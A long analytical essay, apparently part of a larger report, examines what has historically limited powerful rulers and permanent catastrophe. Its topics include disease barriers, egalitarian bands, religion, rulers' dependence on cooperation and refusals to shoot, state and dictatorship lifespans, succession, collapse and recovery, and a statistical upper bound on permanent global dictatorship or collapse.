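Disease protected many societies in tropical Africa from European armies for centuries. The historian Philip Curtin reported that from 1817 to 1836, 483 per 1,000 British soldiers in Sierra Leone died each year, compared with about 15 per 1,000 soldiers in Britain. Malaria and yellow fever were the main causes of death. African soldiers in the same place died at a small fraction of the European rate, because many had inherited some resistance or survived infection as children.

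Quinine, a drug from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, made disease less of a barrier. About 40 of roughly 150 Europeans died on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841. In 1854 William Baikie gave his crew quinine daily on a voyage up the same river, and none of them died. Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine-tenths by 1914, including Leopold's Congo.

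Quinine can't explain all of this. Europeans also had steamships and better guns, and they recruited many African soldiers. Disease still killed many soldiers in some armies, but it no longer reliably prevented conquest. When France invaded Madagascar in 1895, disease killed more than 5,000 of its troops and combat killed only about two dozen, but France took the island anyway.

Fever did not protect Africans from the slave trade, even when it kept European armies out of Africa. European traders bought captives from African rulers and merchants on the coast and forced about 12.5 million people onto ships bound for the Americas. Resistance to malaria may have made Africans more attractive to slaveholders. Elena Esposito found in *The Side Effects of Immunity* (2022) that after a deadlier form of malaria reached the present-day United States, slavery grew more in counties where the disease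 could spread more easily.

In Saint-Domingue, disease helped people who had already freed themselves from slavery. Napoleon's army, led by Charles Leclerc, landed in early 1802. Toussaint Louverture, the colony's Black governor, planned to burn the towns and hold out until the rainy season, when he expected fever to destroy the French. The French captured him in June, but yellow fever was already spreading through their army. Most adults who had grown up on the island were immune because they had caught the disease as children.

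Leclerc was dead by November. France sent about 60,000 troops in all, and by most estimates well over half of them died, more from disease than from fighting. The French also lost because news that France was restoring slavery in Guadeloupe drove many Black officers who had joined Leclerc back into revolt, and because the British navy cut off reinforcements from 1803. Haiti declared independence in January 1804. Its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, was immune to yellow fever, so the disease that had helped remove the French did not limit his power. He made himself emperor that year and forced many former slaves to keep working on plantations.

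### Epidemics in the Americas

After 1492, disease favoured the invaders. Native Americans had never encountered smallpox or measles, while most European adults had survived them in childhood. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac within about three months of his taking power. Hernán Cortés captured the capital in August 1521. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac in the 1520s. Two of his sons fought a civil war over the succession, and Francisco Pizarro captured the winner in 1532 with fewer than 200 men.

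Nobody knows how many people lived in the Americas before 1492. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated 8.4 million in 1939, and Henry Dobyns estimated 90 to 112 million in 1966. The geographer William Denevan's 1992 estimate of about 54 million is closer to what many scholars now accept. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) combined regional estimates to get about 60 million, and calculated that the population had fallen by around 90% by 1600.

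These figures depend on thin records. Researchers often start from a later colonial count and work backwards using an assumed death rate, so a small change in that rate makes a large difference to the estimate. If 5 million people survived, a 90% death rate implies an original population of 50 million, while a 95% rate implies 100 million. The historian David Henige attacked the highest estimates in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998), but even the low estimates imply a catastrophe.

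Historians also disagree about how much of it to blame on disease. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) holds that these diseases killed people largely regardless of how well fed they had been. But *Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Catherine Cameron and others, stresses that war, forced labour and hunger made epidemics deadlier and kept populations from recovering. Disease made conquest easier, but the Spanish also chose to work people to death. On the island of Hispaniola, the Indigenous population had collapsed under Spanish rule before the first recorded smallpox epidemic there in 1518.

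Epidemics did not make conquest certain either. Cortés needed tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The Mapuche of southern Chile also suffered epidemics, but they stayed independent of Spain. The Chilean army conquered them only in the early 1880s, when it had railways and telegraphs.

Europeans occasionally tried to spread disease on purpose. In 1763 the British at Fort Pitt, in present-day Pittsburgh, gave Delaware envoys two blankets and a handkerchief from a smallpox hospital. Smallpox was already in the region, so historians can't tell whether the gifts infected anyone.

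### Bargaining power after the Black Death

The Black Death killed something like a third to a half of all Europeans between 1347 and 1351. Workers became scarcer, so those who survived could demand more. The English government passed laws in 1349 and 1351 to hold wages at their old levels, but employers broke them to attract workers. Prices rose too, so workers gained little at first. By the mid-fifteenth century, though, an English labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, by common estimates. In 1381, rebels demanded an end to serfdom, and the king promised it but went back on his word. Serfdom had still largely disappeared in England by 1500, as lords competed for tenants.

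Many peasants east of the river Elbe lost freedom over the following centuries. A Polish law of 1496 allowed only one peasant a year to leave each village, and Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants to the land permanently. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour could cause serfdom as well as end it. When land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so landowners have to pay them well or stop them from leaving, and they gain more from using force as workers become scarcer.

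Scarcity therefore gave workers more bargaining power and lords more reason to coerce them, and the outcome depended on which side was stronger. The historian Robert Brenner emphasised that western peasants had better-organised villages, which helped them resist their lords. Western Europe also had more towns where a runaway could find work. In the east, nobles controlled many of the local courts and could use the law to return runaways. They also profited from exporting grain to western cities. The plague seems to have been only part of the explanation, since the harshest eastern laws came a century or more later and parts of Poland may have suffered less from it.

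The plague made many peasants in Egypt worse off. Stuart Borsch argues in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005) that landholders there acted together to press the surviving peasants for more, while irrigation works fell into disrepair and harvests shrank. In England, the plague raised wages because lords failed to act together.

A natural obstacle protects people only if it burdens their would-be rulers more than it burdens them, and it doesn't protect them from a ruler who is already on their side of it. Such obstacles also harm many people whom nobody is trying to conquer. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, and ending it would help their families far more than any protection it still offers against foreign armies.

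## Have shared morality and the need for cooperation restrained the powerful?

When no natural obstacle protects people from their ruler, their safety depends on what he, his soldiers and his officials are willing to do. Shared morality can restrain him if he believes in it, or if he needs help from people who do.

### Bands that unite against bullies

Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, custom required a hunter who had killed a large animal to say that he had seen nothing much. The people who helped carry the meat home then complained loudly that it was a pile of bones and not worth the walk. A healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and that his pride will someday make him kill somebody.

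In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm gathered reports about hunter-gatherers on several continents and concluded that nomadic bands stay equal because the weaker members unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. They usually begin with mockery. When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they openly showed that he amused them. If mockery fails, people may ignore a leader's orders, stop speaking to him or simply leave, as Geronimo's Apache followers did when his plans became almost suicidal. As a last resort they kill him. Bands often had one of the man's own relatives do it, which avoided a feud.

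*Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) uses the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for an arrangement in which followers dominate their leaders. It works partly because the men own weapons that can kill large game, so others could kill even the strongest man while he sleeps.

The evidence is thin. Boehm surveyed perhaps half of the ethnography available in English or French and found only a few dozen usable reports, too few for statistics. Many of the execution stories probably came from a band's oral tradition, not from anything an anthropologist saw. One case that doesn't fit his theory is a shaman in Greenland who killed repeatedly while his frightened neighbours treated him with great respect. Nobody had stopped him by the end of the explorers' account. The equality was also mostly among men, who often kept a good deal of authority over their wives and children.

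Boehm believed that humans generally lived as equals until about 12,000 years ago. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* lists some challenges to that view, including signs of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. This example doesn't refute Boehm's claim, because he limited it to nomads, and many peoples on that coast lived in permanent villages and stored food. But nobody knows how many prehistoric foragers lived like the !Kung.

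### Did larger societies choose to limit their rulers?

Mockery works best on someone who has to live with the people mocking him. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* gives a common account in which, as groups grow, decisions by the whole community become unwieldy and chiefs and kings appear. Graeber and Wengrow (2018) dispute this in *How to change the course of human history*, claiming that egalitarian cities, and even regional confederacies, have been quite common.

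Graeber and Wengrow also argue that people deliberately switched between political systems. In the nineteenth century, Cheyenne and Lakota bands gathered in late summer for the buffalo hunt and appointed police who could imprison, whip or fine anyone who endangered it. In their account, this authority lapsed once the hunt and the rituals after it were over.

Graeber and Wengrow expanded the argument in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). In *Resetting History's Dial?*, Scheidel (2022) replied that the book offers only one solid case of a large city without clear signs of highly centralised rule. That city, Teotihuacan in Mexico, had about 100,000 residents. Around 300 CE, or perhaps earlier, its people stopped building pyramids and began building good stone apartment compounds, but nobody knows who governed them. Graeber and Wengrow also call Tlaxcala, another Mexican state, a democracy, although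 50 to 100 mostly hereditary nobles ran it. Scheidel adds that eastern North Americans could abandon their rulers after the city of Cahokia declined because the region was thinly populated. Elsewhere that option had mostly disappeared, and around the beginning of the Common Era up to three-quarters of all people lived in just four empires.

Scheidel is persuasive about the long-run trend towards hierarchy, but a large population doesn't seem to require an autocrat. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) scored 40 cases from 31 past societies for how autocratic they were, using signs such as palaces, monuments to rulers and open spaces where people could assemble. Feinman says in Nautilus' *What archaeology reveals about the rise of all powerful rulers* that population size explained only about a quarter of the variation.

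How a government funded itself best predicted how autocratic it was. Rulers with external sources of income, such as control of long-distance trade, tended to be more autocratic than those who relied on taxes from their own people. The researchers picked societies they knew well, and a palace is only indirect evidence of autocracy. Still, the pattern makes sense if rulers treat people better when they need something from them.

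### Does religion restrain rulers or serve them?

Religion can restrain a ruler by teaching him that he is subject to a higher law, or strengthen him by teaching his subjects that he is descended from the gods. Watts and colleagues (2016), in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, examined an extreme case of religion strengthening rulers. They studied 93 traditional societies that spoke Austronesian languages, a family that stretches from Madagascar to Easter Island. According to Quartz's *Was a modern, unjust society built on the bones of human sacrifice?*, sacrifice occurred in 5 of the 20 egalitarian societies, 17 of the 46 moderately stratified ones and 18 of the 27 highly stratified ones. Chiefs and priests usually ordered the killings, and the victims were often slaves or other people of low status.

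These counts don't show whether sacrifice strengthened hierarchy or hierarchy led to sacrifice, so the researchers tested which came first using the same language-tree method as Opie and Atkinson. They found that sacrifice made societies less likely to lose their hierarchies and more likely to develop rigid inherited classes. The method works less well when neighbouring societies copy each other's customs, and Scientific American warned against generalising too far from any study of this kind.

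Moralizing gods, who punish wrongdoing and might be expected to do more for the weak, usually appeared after a society had become complex, according to a 2019 paper in *Nature* by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues. The paper used data on 414 societies from Seshat, a databank of world history, to test whether belief in such gods helped large societies form. It reported that the gods often appeared once a society had about a million people. The Complexity Science Hub summarised the result as showing that complexity did not require moralizing gods, though they might help to sustain large empires.

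Critics led by Bret Beheim then found that information about gods was missing for about 60% of the observations, and that the analysis had treated those gaps as evidence that people had no such belief. Many early societies left no writing, so their gods could easily seem to have appeared later than they did. Retraction Watch reported that Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 because their own reanalysis had weakened its conclusions. A revised version came out in another journal in June 2022, according to an updated notice from Keio University (2019), and still found that the gods came later. A companion analysis led by Peter Turchin found that warfare helped produce both large societies and moralizing religions, so neither necessarily caused the other.

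None of this work measured whether belief in gods restrained kings. Belief in a god who punishes theft among villagers may be very useful to the king who taxes them. A religion can restrain a ruler only if it can turn people against him.

In Chinese political thought, the Mandate of Heaven set a moral limit on rulers. The Zhou kings, who overthrew the Shang dynasty around 1046 BCE, said that Heaven had withdrawn its mandate from a wicked king. Mencius later argued that killing such a man was not regicide. Emperors took the idea seriously enough to cut taxes or publicly blame themselves after floods and famines. But no court or priesthood had the authority to declare the mandate lost. In practice a rebel proved it by winning, and the doctrine then legitimised him. The founder of the Ming dynasty had come to power this way, and in 1394 his scholars cut about 85 passages from the book of Mencius's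 teachings, including some on the right to resist.

Medieval popes could formally condemn a king, but Pope Gregory VII's condemnations of Henry IV of Germany had force only when armed men were ready to act on them. In 1076 Gregory excommunicated Henry and released his subjects from their oaths. German princes who already wanted to be rid of Henry threatened to replace him unless he won absolution within a year, so he crossed the Alps in winter and did penance outside the castle of Canossa. When Gregory excommunicated him again in 1080, Henry had more support. He captured Rome, installed his own pope and had himself crowned emperor, and Gregory died in exile.

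The church could also free a king from other limits. Magna Carta bound King John of England to respect certain rights, but Pope Innocent III annulled it in 1215 because John was by then his vassal and had asked him to.

### When morality was expensive

Morality is easiest to tell from self-interest when doing the right thing requires sacrifice. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading countries when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Over the next sixty years, it sent warships against slave ships and bribed or bullied other governments into signing treaties against the trade. The navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed roughly 150,000 people. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain lost nearly 2% of its national income a year to the campaign, mostly through damage to its sugar colonies and trade, as well as about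 5,000 lives in total.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still growing and profitable when Parliament acted, and most historians now accept much of his case. Kaufmann and Pape credit a religious movement whose votes governments needed to stay in power. If they are right, politicians didn't have to share the abolitionists' morality to act on it.

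The campaign had serious limits. Slave ships still carried about 3 million people from Africa after 1807. Slavery continued in the British Caribbean until the 1830s, when Parliament paid £20 million to the slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The campaign also complicates the view that rivals restrain the powerful, because Britain could police the Atlantic only by dominating it. Brazil suppressed its slave trade in 1850, after British warships entered its ports to seize slave ships.

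The nuclear taboo is a more disputed example. About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, and the United States lost without using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that American officials had come to consider their use morally unacceptable. Some of her best evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they had to find a way to remove it, which suggests that it was having an effect.

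US officials also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The jungle offered few good targets, China or the Soviet Union might have responded, and using the weapons could have encouraged others to do the same. Tannenwald accepts that these reasons mattered but thinks they were not enough to explain the decision.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly the American public holds the taboo against using nuclear weapons. They asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When the two were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. When the nuclear attack had a 90% chance of success and the conventional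 one 45%, about half did.

People answering a survey don't bear the consequences of their answers, and Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials, who may feel the taboo more strongly. But if the survey is a fair guide, public disgust would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons, and restraint would depend heavily on the few people advising him.

### Why rulers need many hands

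Rulers depend on other people's cooperation, as Roman emperors depended on the Praetorian Guard. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that an emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but needed his guards to support him willingly. On this view, how much a ruler is restrained depends on how many people he must keep happy.

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), models how leaders stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who could have a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs to keep his position. He can reward his supporters privately, with money or jobs, or provide public goods such as roads and safety.

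Suppose a ruler has 1,000 coins a year and needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. If he divided all the money among the ten, each would get 100 coins. A supporter who deserts to a rival has only a 1% chance of a lasting place among the rival's ten, so he can expect about one coin a year on average. Unless the rival offers a large reward up front, the ruler can keep him loyal for little more than that and keep the rest. If the selectorate had only 20 members, the chance would be 50% and loyalty would cost more than 50 coins. If the ruler needed 100,000 supporters, he could give each only a hundredth of a coin, so he would do better to spend the money on something they can all use.

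In selectorate theory, subjects fare worst when a ruler depends on a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, as in many rigged one-party systems. The theory also offers an explanation for why Leopold II ruled Belgium and the Congo so differently, since he needed broad support in Belgium but only a few officials and soldiers in the Congo. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, the coalition a ruler needs could become even smaller.

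The statistical support is weaker than the logic. Coalition size is hard to observe, and the original study estimated it partly from features that also define democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) reported that many of the main results disappeared when they controlled for democracy in the usual way. The basic model also assumes that supporters care only about what they receive, so it can't represent a soldier who gives up his career because he won't shoot unarmed people.

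### Orders to shoot

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Around 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, and hospitals had prepared for casualties. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. Three local party officials had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in the district, phoned Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and pulled his forces back. Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost office nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

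Hackenberg may have held back because he recoiled from a massacre or only because the crowd was so large. The motives of those who held back are just as uncertain in the Moscow coup of August 1991, when the head of the KGB, the defence minister and other senior officials detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with thousands of supporters around it. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit were unwilling to storm the building, and several senior commanders stalled or changed sides. Three protesters died, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

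Some of those officers said they didn't want to kill fellow citizens. But in *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the same side as other soldiers, because they fear a civil war within the army. If so, moral objections can matter even when few people hold them, because a handful of open refusals may persuade everyone else that the order will fail.

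In Beijing in 1989, refusals within the army did not spread far enough to stop the crackdown on protesters. The leadership declared martial law on 20 May, and crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. The leaders brought in perhaps 200,000 troops from several regions, and on the night of 3 June soldiers shot their way towards Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand. The 38th Army, under its new commander, did much of the killing.

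Deng Xiaoping and other party elders had already sidelined the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, who opposed martial law, and they were prepared to take responsibility for the order. In the case of Leipzig, nobody in Berlin would take responsibility in time. A ruler who needs many people to carry out his orders doesn't need any particular one of them, so refusal works only when he can't find replacements quickly enough.

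### How often does mass refusal work?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent ones succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think nonviolent campaigns do better mainly because more people are willing to join. A large and varied crowd can stop work and withhold taxes. It is also more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, which makes the soldiers more reluctant to shoot.

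The comparison may overstate how well nonviolence works. People may turn to violence where the government is already too brutal for peaceful protest, and the data can miss peaceful movements that the police crushed before they grew large. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for how harsh and powerful each government was and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but no such adjustment can be complete. They also counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal, even if that only replaced one bad ruler with another.

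The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has since fallen, from about 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, according to Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020). Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth noted that recent movements had been smaller at their peak and had relied more on street marches than on strikes. Governments had also learned from earlier revolutions how to divide protesters and keep their own forces loyal. When hundreds of thousands of Belarusians protested against Alexander Lukashenko's claim to have won the 2020 election, some police officers resigned, but most stayed loyal, and he kept power with Russian support.

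## Why has no dictatorship or collapse been both global and permanent?

No dictatorship or collapse has been both global and permanent, mostly because every ruler so far has been mortal and every dictatorship and collapse has left outsiders who could help undo it. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, for example, survived the protests of 2020, but he turned 72 in August 2026 and will eventually die. It is harder to say what this record implies about the future, because a dangerous world that had been lucky so far would have the same record.

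### How long states last

A state's hazard, its chance of ending in a given year, might stay constant or change as the state ages. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) notes that an adult human's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years. If states aged in the same way, an old empire would be in far more danger than a young one. If their hazard were constant, an empire's age would not help predict how long it had left.

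Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires from before about 600 CE and found that a constant yearly risk of ending fitted the data well. The empires lasted 220 years on average. The data in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* range from about 30 years for one Central Asian empire to 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran. An average of 220 years implies a risk of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an empire has about a 63% chance of lasting another century, whether 20 years old or 200.

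Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires. They lasted 298 years on average, and a constant hazard fitted their lifespans too. His statistical test was lenient, though, because he calculated the average from the same data he compared with the prediction.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues got a different result in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which examined 324 states from 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. A state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries, then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database showed a similar pattern.

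These findings conflict less than they seem to. Forty-one empires are too few to show a modest rise in risk. Ciliberti's empires were already about two-thirds of their maximum size when their records began, so his data may leave out the early period in which Scheffer's team found states to be safer. The average risk can also stay flat while individual states weaken with age, if the most fragile fall early and the survivors were sturdier from the start.

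A regime can become permanent only if its risk of ending falls towards zero, and none of these studies found such a fall. At Arbesman's rate, only about 1% of empires would last 1,000 years.

But the end of a state is often less dramatic than it sounds, so the lifespans of states exaggerate how often people have escaped from autocracy. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes the database that Scheffer's team used, which now covers more than 440 states. In it, a state can end with the collapse of a whole society, but also with a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire, or with a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Emperors ruled China for about 2,100 years, several times longer than any of their dynasties lasted, and peasants usually had no more say in government after a change of dynasty than before it.

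Nobody knows why states might weaken with age. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) attributes the decline to the burden of administration. In its model, an empire expands at a steady rate at first, but the burden of running it grows exponentially until it outweighs the gains and the empire shrinks. The model closely matches the rise and fall of fourteen empires. Britain's overseas Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which is close to the growth rate the model requires.

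This is weak evidence that empires must fall. Decline is an assumption of the model, because the burden grows whatever the rulers do. All fourteen empires had also already declined. Roman and colleagues smoothed their data to remove abrupt changes, which they treated as probable artefacts of record-keeping. One of these was Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. That loss was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822, and it had more to do with a revolt than with a slowly growing burden.

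Most modern dictatorships have not lasted as long as the old empires. In a 1999 count by Barbara Geddes, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the communists ruled Russia for 74. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, says in an article on totalitarianism that no one has yet kept an oppressive regime unchanged for more than about a century.

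### When a ruler dies

States last much longer than their rulers. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports that Chinese emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate from 221 BCE to 1911 CE, with a half-life of ten years. An emperor had an even chance of lasting another ten years, whether after one year on the throne or thirty. But *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) finds that a constant rate does not fit the violent deaths of Roman emperors.

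An autocrat who wants his regime to outlive him faces a dilemma. If he names no heir, his supporters have little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because he can't promise that anyone will reward them after his death. If he does name one, the heir gains the power and a motive to overthrow him. The economist Gordon Tullock thought primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, was a good compromise because everybody knows who comes next and a son is usually young enough to wait.

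*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. This happened to 16% of monarchs under primogeniture, 49% where elites elected the monarch, and 57% where the throne passed to the ruler's brother. Average reigns were about 22, 12 and 9 years, respectively.

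Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, which would make it look more effective than it was. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared different periods within the same states. The yearly risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election.

Primogeniture also put children and incompetents on the throne. For the first two or three centuries, it seems to have made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies, but later it became an advantage. Eleven states in the study never adopted it, and all had lost their independence by the early nineteenth century, nine through conquest. Of the nineteen that always used it, ten survived and only one fell to a conqueror. The numbers are small, but competition between states seems to have helped spread a rule that made kings harder to remove.

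Even so, a later study of 28 states over 800 years found that successions after monarchs' natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, though hereditary rules reduced it (quoted in Opalo, 2020, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*).

Modern autocrats have more to fear from their colleagues than from old age. Kokkonen and Sundell cite Milan Svolik's finding that most autocrats who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those exits. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived 92% of those deaths. The remaining elite often have strong reasons to agree on a successor quickly.

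Assassination seems to do more to change the system. *Hit or Miss* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful attempts on leaders' lives with failed ones between 1875 and 2004. A comparison with peaceful countries would be misleading, because countries where a leader is killed may already be in turmoil. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than in the year after a failed attempt. The effect is substantial, but most assassinations of autocrats did not bring democracy.

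A regime can also survive its founder and still abandon what he wanted, as China did after Mao. A dictator can choose his heir, but so far he has had no way to stop the heir from changing his mind. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and made him swear loyalty to the principles of the Spanish dictatorship. Franco died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution with the new king's support.

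### Three generations in North Korea

North Korea is the strongest evidence that a dictatorship can survive succession. Kim Il-sung led the country from its foundation in 1948 until he died in 1994, when his son Kim Jong-il took over. A famine followed that killed at least several hundred thousand people, but the regime survived. When Kim Jong-il died in 2011, his son Kim Jong-un succeeded him while still in his twenties. No other modern dictatorship, apart from traditional monarchies, has reached a third generation of one family.

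Tullock's argument fits these successions well, since both heirs were much younger than the men they replaced. But Kim Jong-il had been the public heir for fourteen years, while Kim Jong-un first appeared in that role little more than a year before his father's death. He made up for the short preparation with violence, having his powerful uncle executed in 2013. In 2017 assassins killed his half-brother with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport, and South Korea and the United States believe he sent them. Senior officials also have a reason to stay loyal that few other elites share, since South Korea might absorb the country and put them on trial if the regime fell.

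Outside help also mattered in North Korea. Soviet forces put Kim Il-sung in power. A Chinese army saved his state from defeat in 1950, and China is still by far its largest trading partner. The dictatorship has survived repeated successions, but we cannot conclude from this that one without powerful allies could do the same.

Its 78 years are also less surprising than they look. If every modern dictatorship had a constant 5% chance of falling each year, the average one would last about twenty years, but about 2% would last 78 years or more. Geddes, Wright and Frantz counted 280 autocratic regimes since 1946, so we should expect a few long survivors even if none had discovered a special method. Two successful transfers of power are too few to show that the method is reliable. If each had an even chance of success, both would still succeed a quarter of the time.

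Other ruling families have lost power after passing it to a son. The Somozas fell in Nicaragua in 1979, the Duvaliers in Haiti in 1986 and the Assads in Syria in 2024. Kim Jong-un has appeared in public with his daughter since 2022, and South Korean intelligence considers her his likely heir.

### Collapse and recovery

Luke Kemp, who compiled the database of states, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many collapses were good for ordinary people. He uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest. In his account, Goliaths arise where rulers can seize stored food, monopolise weapons and stop their subjects from leaving. Inequality then grows and elites fight over the spoils, until the society is brought down by a drought or invasion it might once have survived.

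Rome is one of his main examples. One calculation quoted in Resilience put wealth inequality in the late western empire at three-quarters of the possible maximum. Skeletons suggest that people in much of its former territory grew taller after the empire fell, which usually means better food or less disease.

The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins gives a much bleaker account in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Good pottery and tiled roofs had been common even in modest Roman households, but they largely disappeared from parts of the west, and in Britain people stopped making pots on a wheel. Both accounts can be true, because lower taxes and more land per person would have helped survivors eat better even as trade and skilled work declined. But skeletons of later generations don't show how many people died in the transition, or whether those people would have thought it worthwhile.

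Civilisation has returned after every collapse so far, though sometimes slowly. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BCE, the Greeks lost their writing system and apparently wrote nothing for about four centuries. The Maya abandoned many of their southern cities in the ninth century, but other Maya cities flourished further north, and millions of Maya are alive today. The Pueblo societies of what is now the American Southwest went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. *Resilience* reports that each recovery was slower than the one before, which may mean that these societies were losing the ability to recover.

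Outsiders helped with several of these recoveries. The Greeks learned to write again by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, and Western Europeans recovered much of Greek science through Arabic translations and Byzantine manuscripts. After a global collapse, survivors would have no unaffected society to borrow from. They might still have books and machines to study, which the Greeks lacked, but nobody has had to rebuild a civilisation after a global collapse.

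### Losses that were permanent

For some species and peoples, local destruction has been irreversible. Europeans first described Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known one by 1768. Billions of passenger pigeons lived in North America in the nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914.

The Beothuk of Newfoundland lost their coastal food supply to European settlers, and violence and tuberculosis killed many who remained. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829, although according to Mi'kmaq oral tradition, some Beothuk had joined other peoples. Russia drove the Ubykh from their land on the Black Sea to the Ottoman Empire in 1864. Their descendants still live in Turkey, but the last fluent speaker of their language died in 1992.

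People can occasionally bring back a language. Nobody had spoken Wampanoag, a language of New England, fluently for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began reviving it in the 1990s. She could do so because written texts had survived, including a Bible from 1663. A language with no surviving records or speakers can't be brought back.

These losses all involved populations that were small or had nowhere safe to go. Eight billion people spread across every continent are much harder to wipe out, but humanity as a whole also has nowhere else to go.

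### What a clean record proves

No global catastrophe or dictatorship has been permanent. That record would be surprising if the yearly chance of a permanent one were high, so we can use it to set an upper bound on that chance. Suppose the chance, *p*, is the same every year. The chance of *n* years without the event is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%. For long records, this is close to 3/*n*, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05.

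States have existed for about 5,000 years, which gives an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 0.06% a year. That sounds small, but over 1,000 years it adds up to a 45% chance. The bound depends heavily on which years we count:

| Years without the event | Upper bound per year | Chance over 100 years at that bound | Chance over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (a cautious age for our species) | 0.0015% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
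| 5,000 (since the first states) | 0.06% | 6% | 45% |
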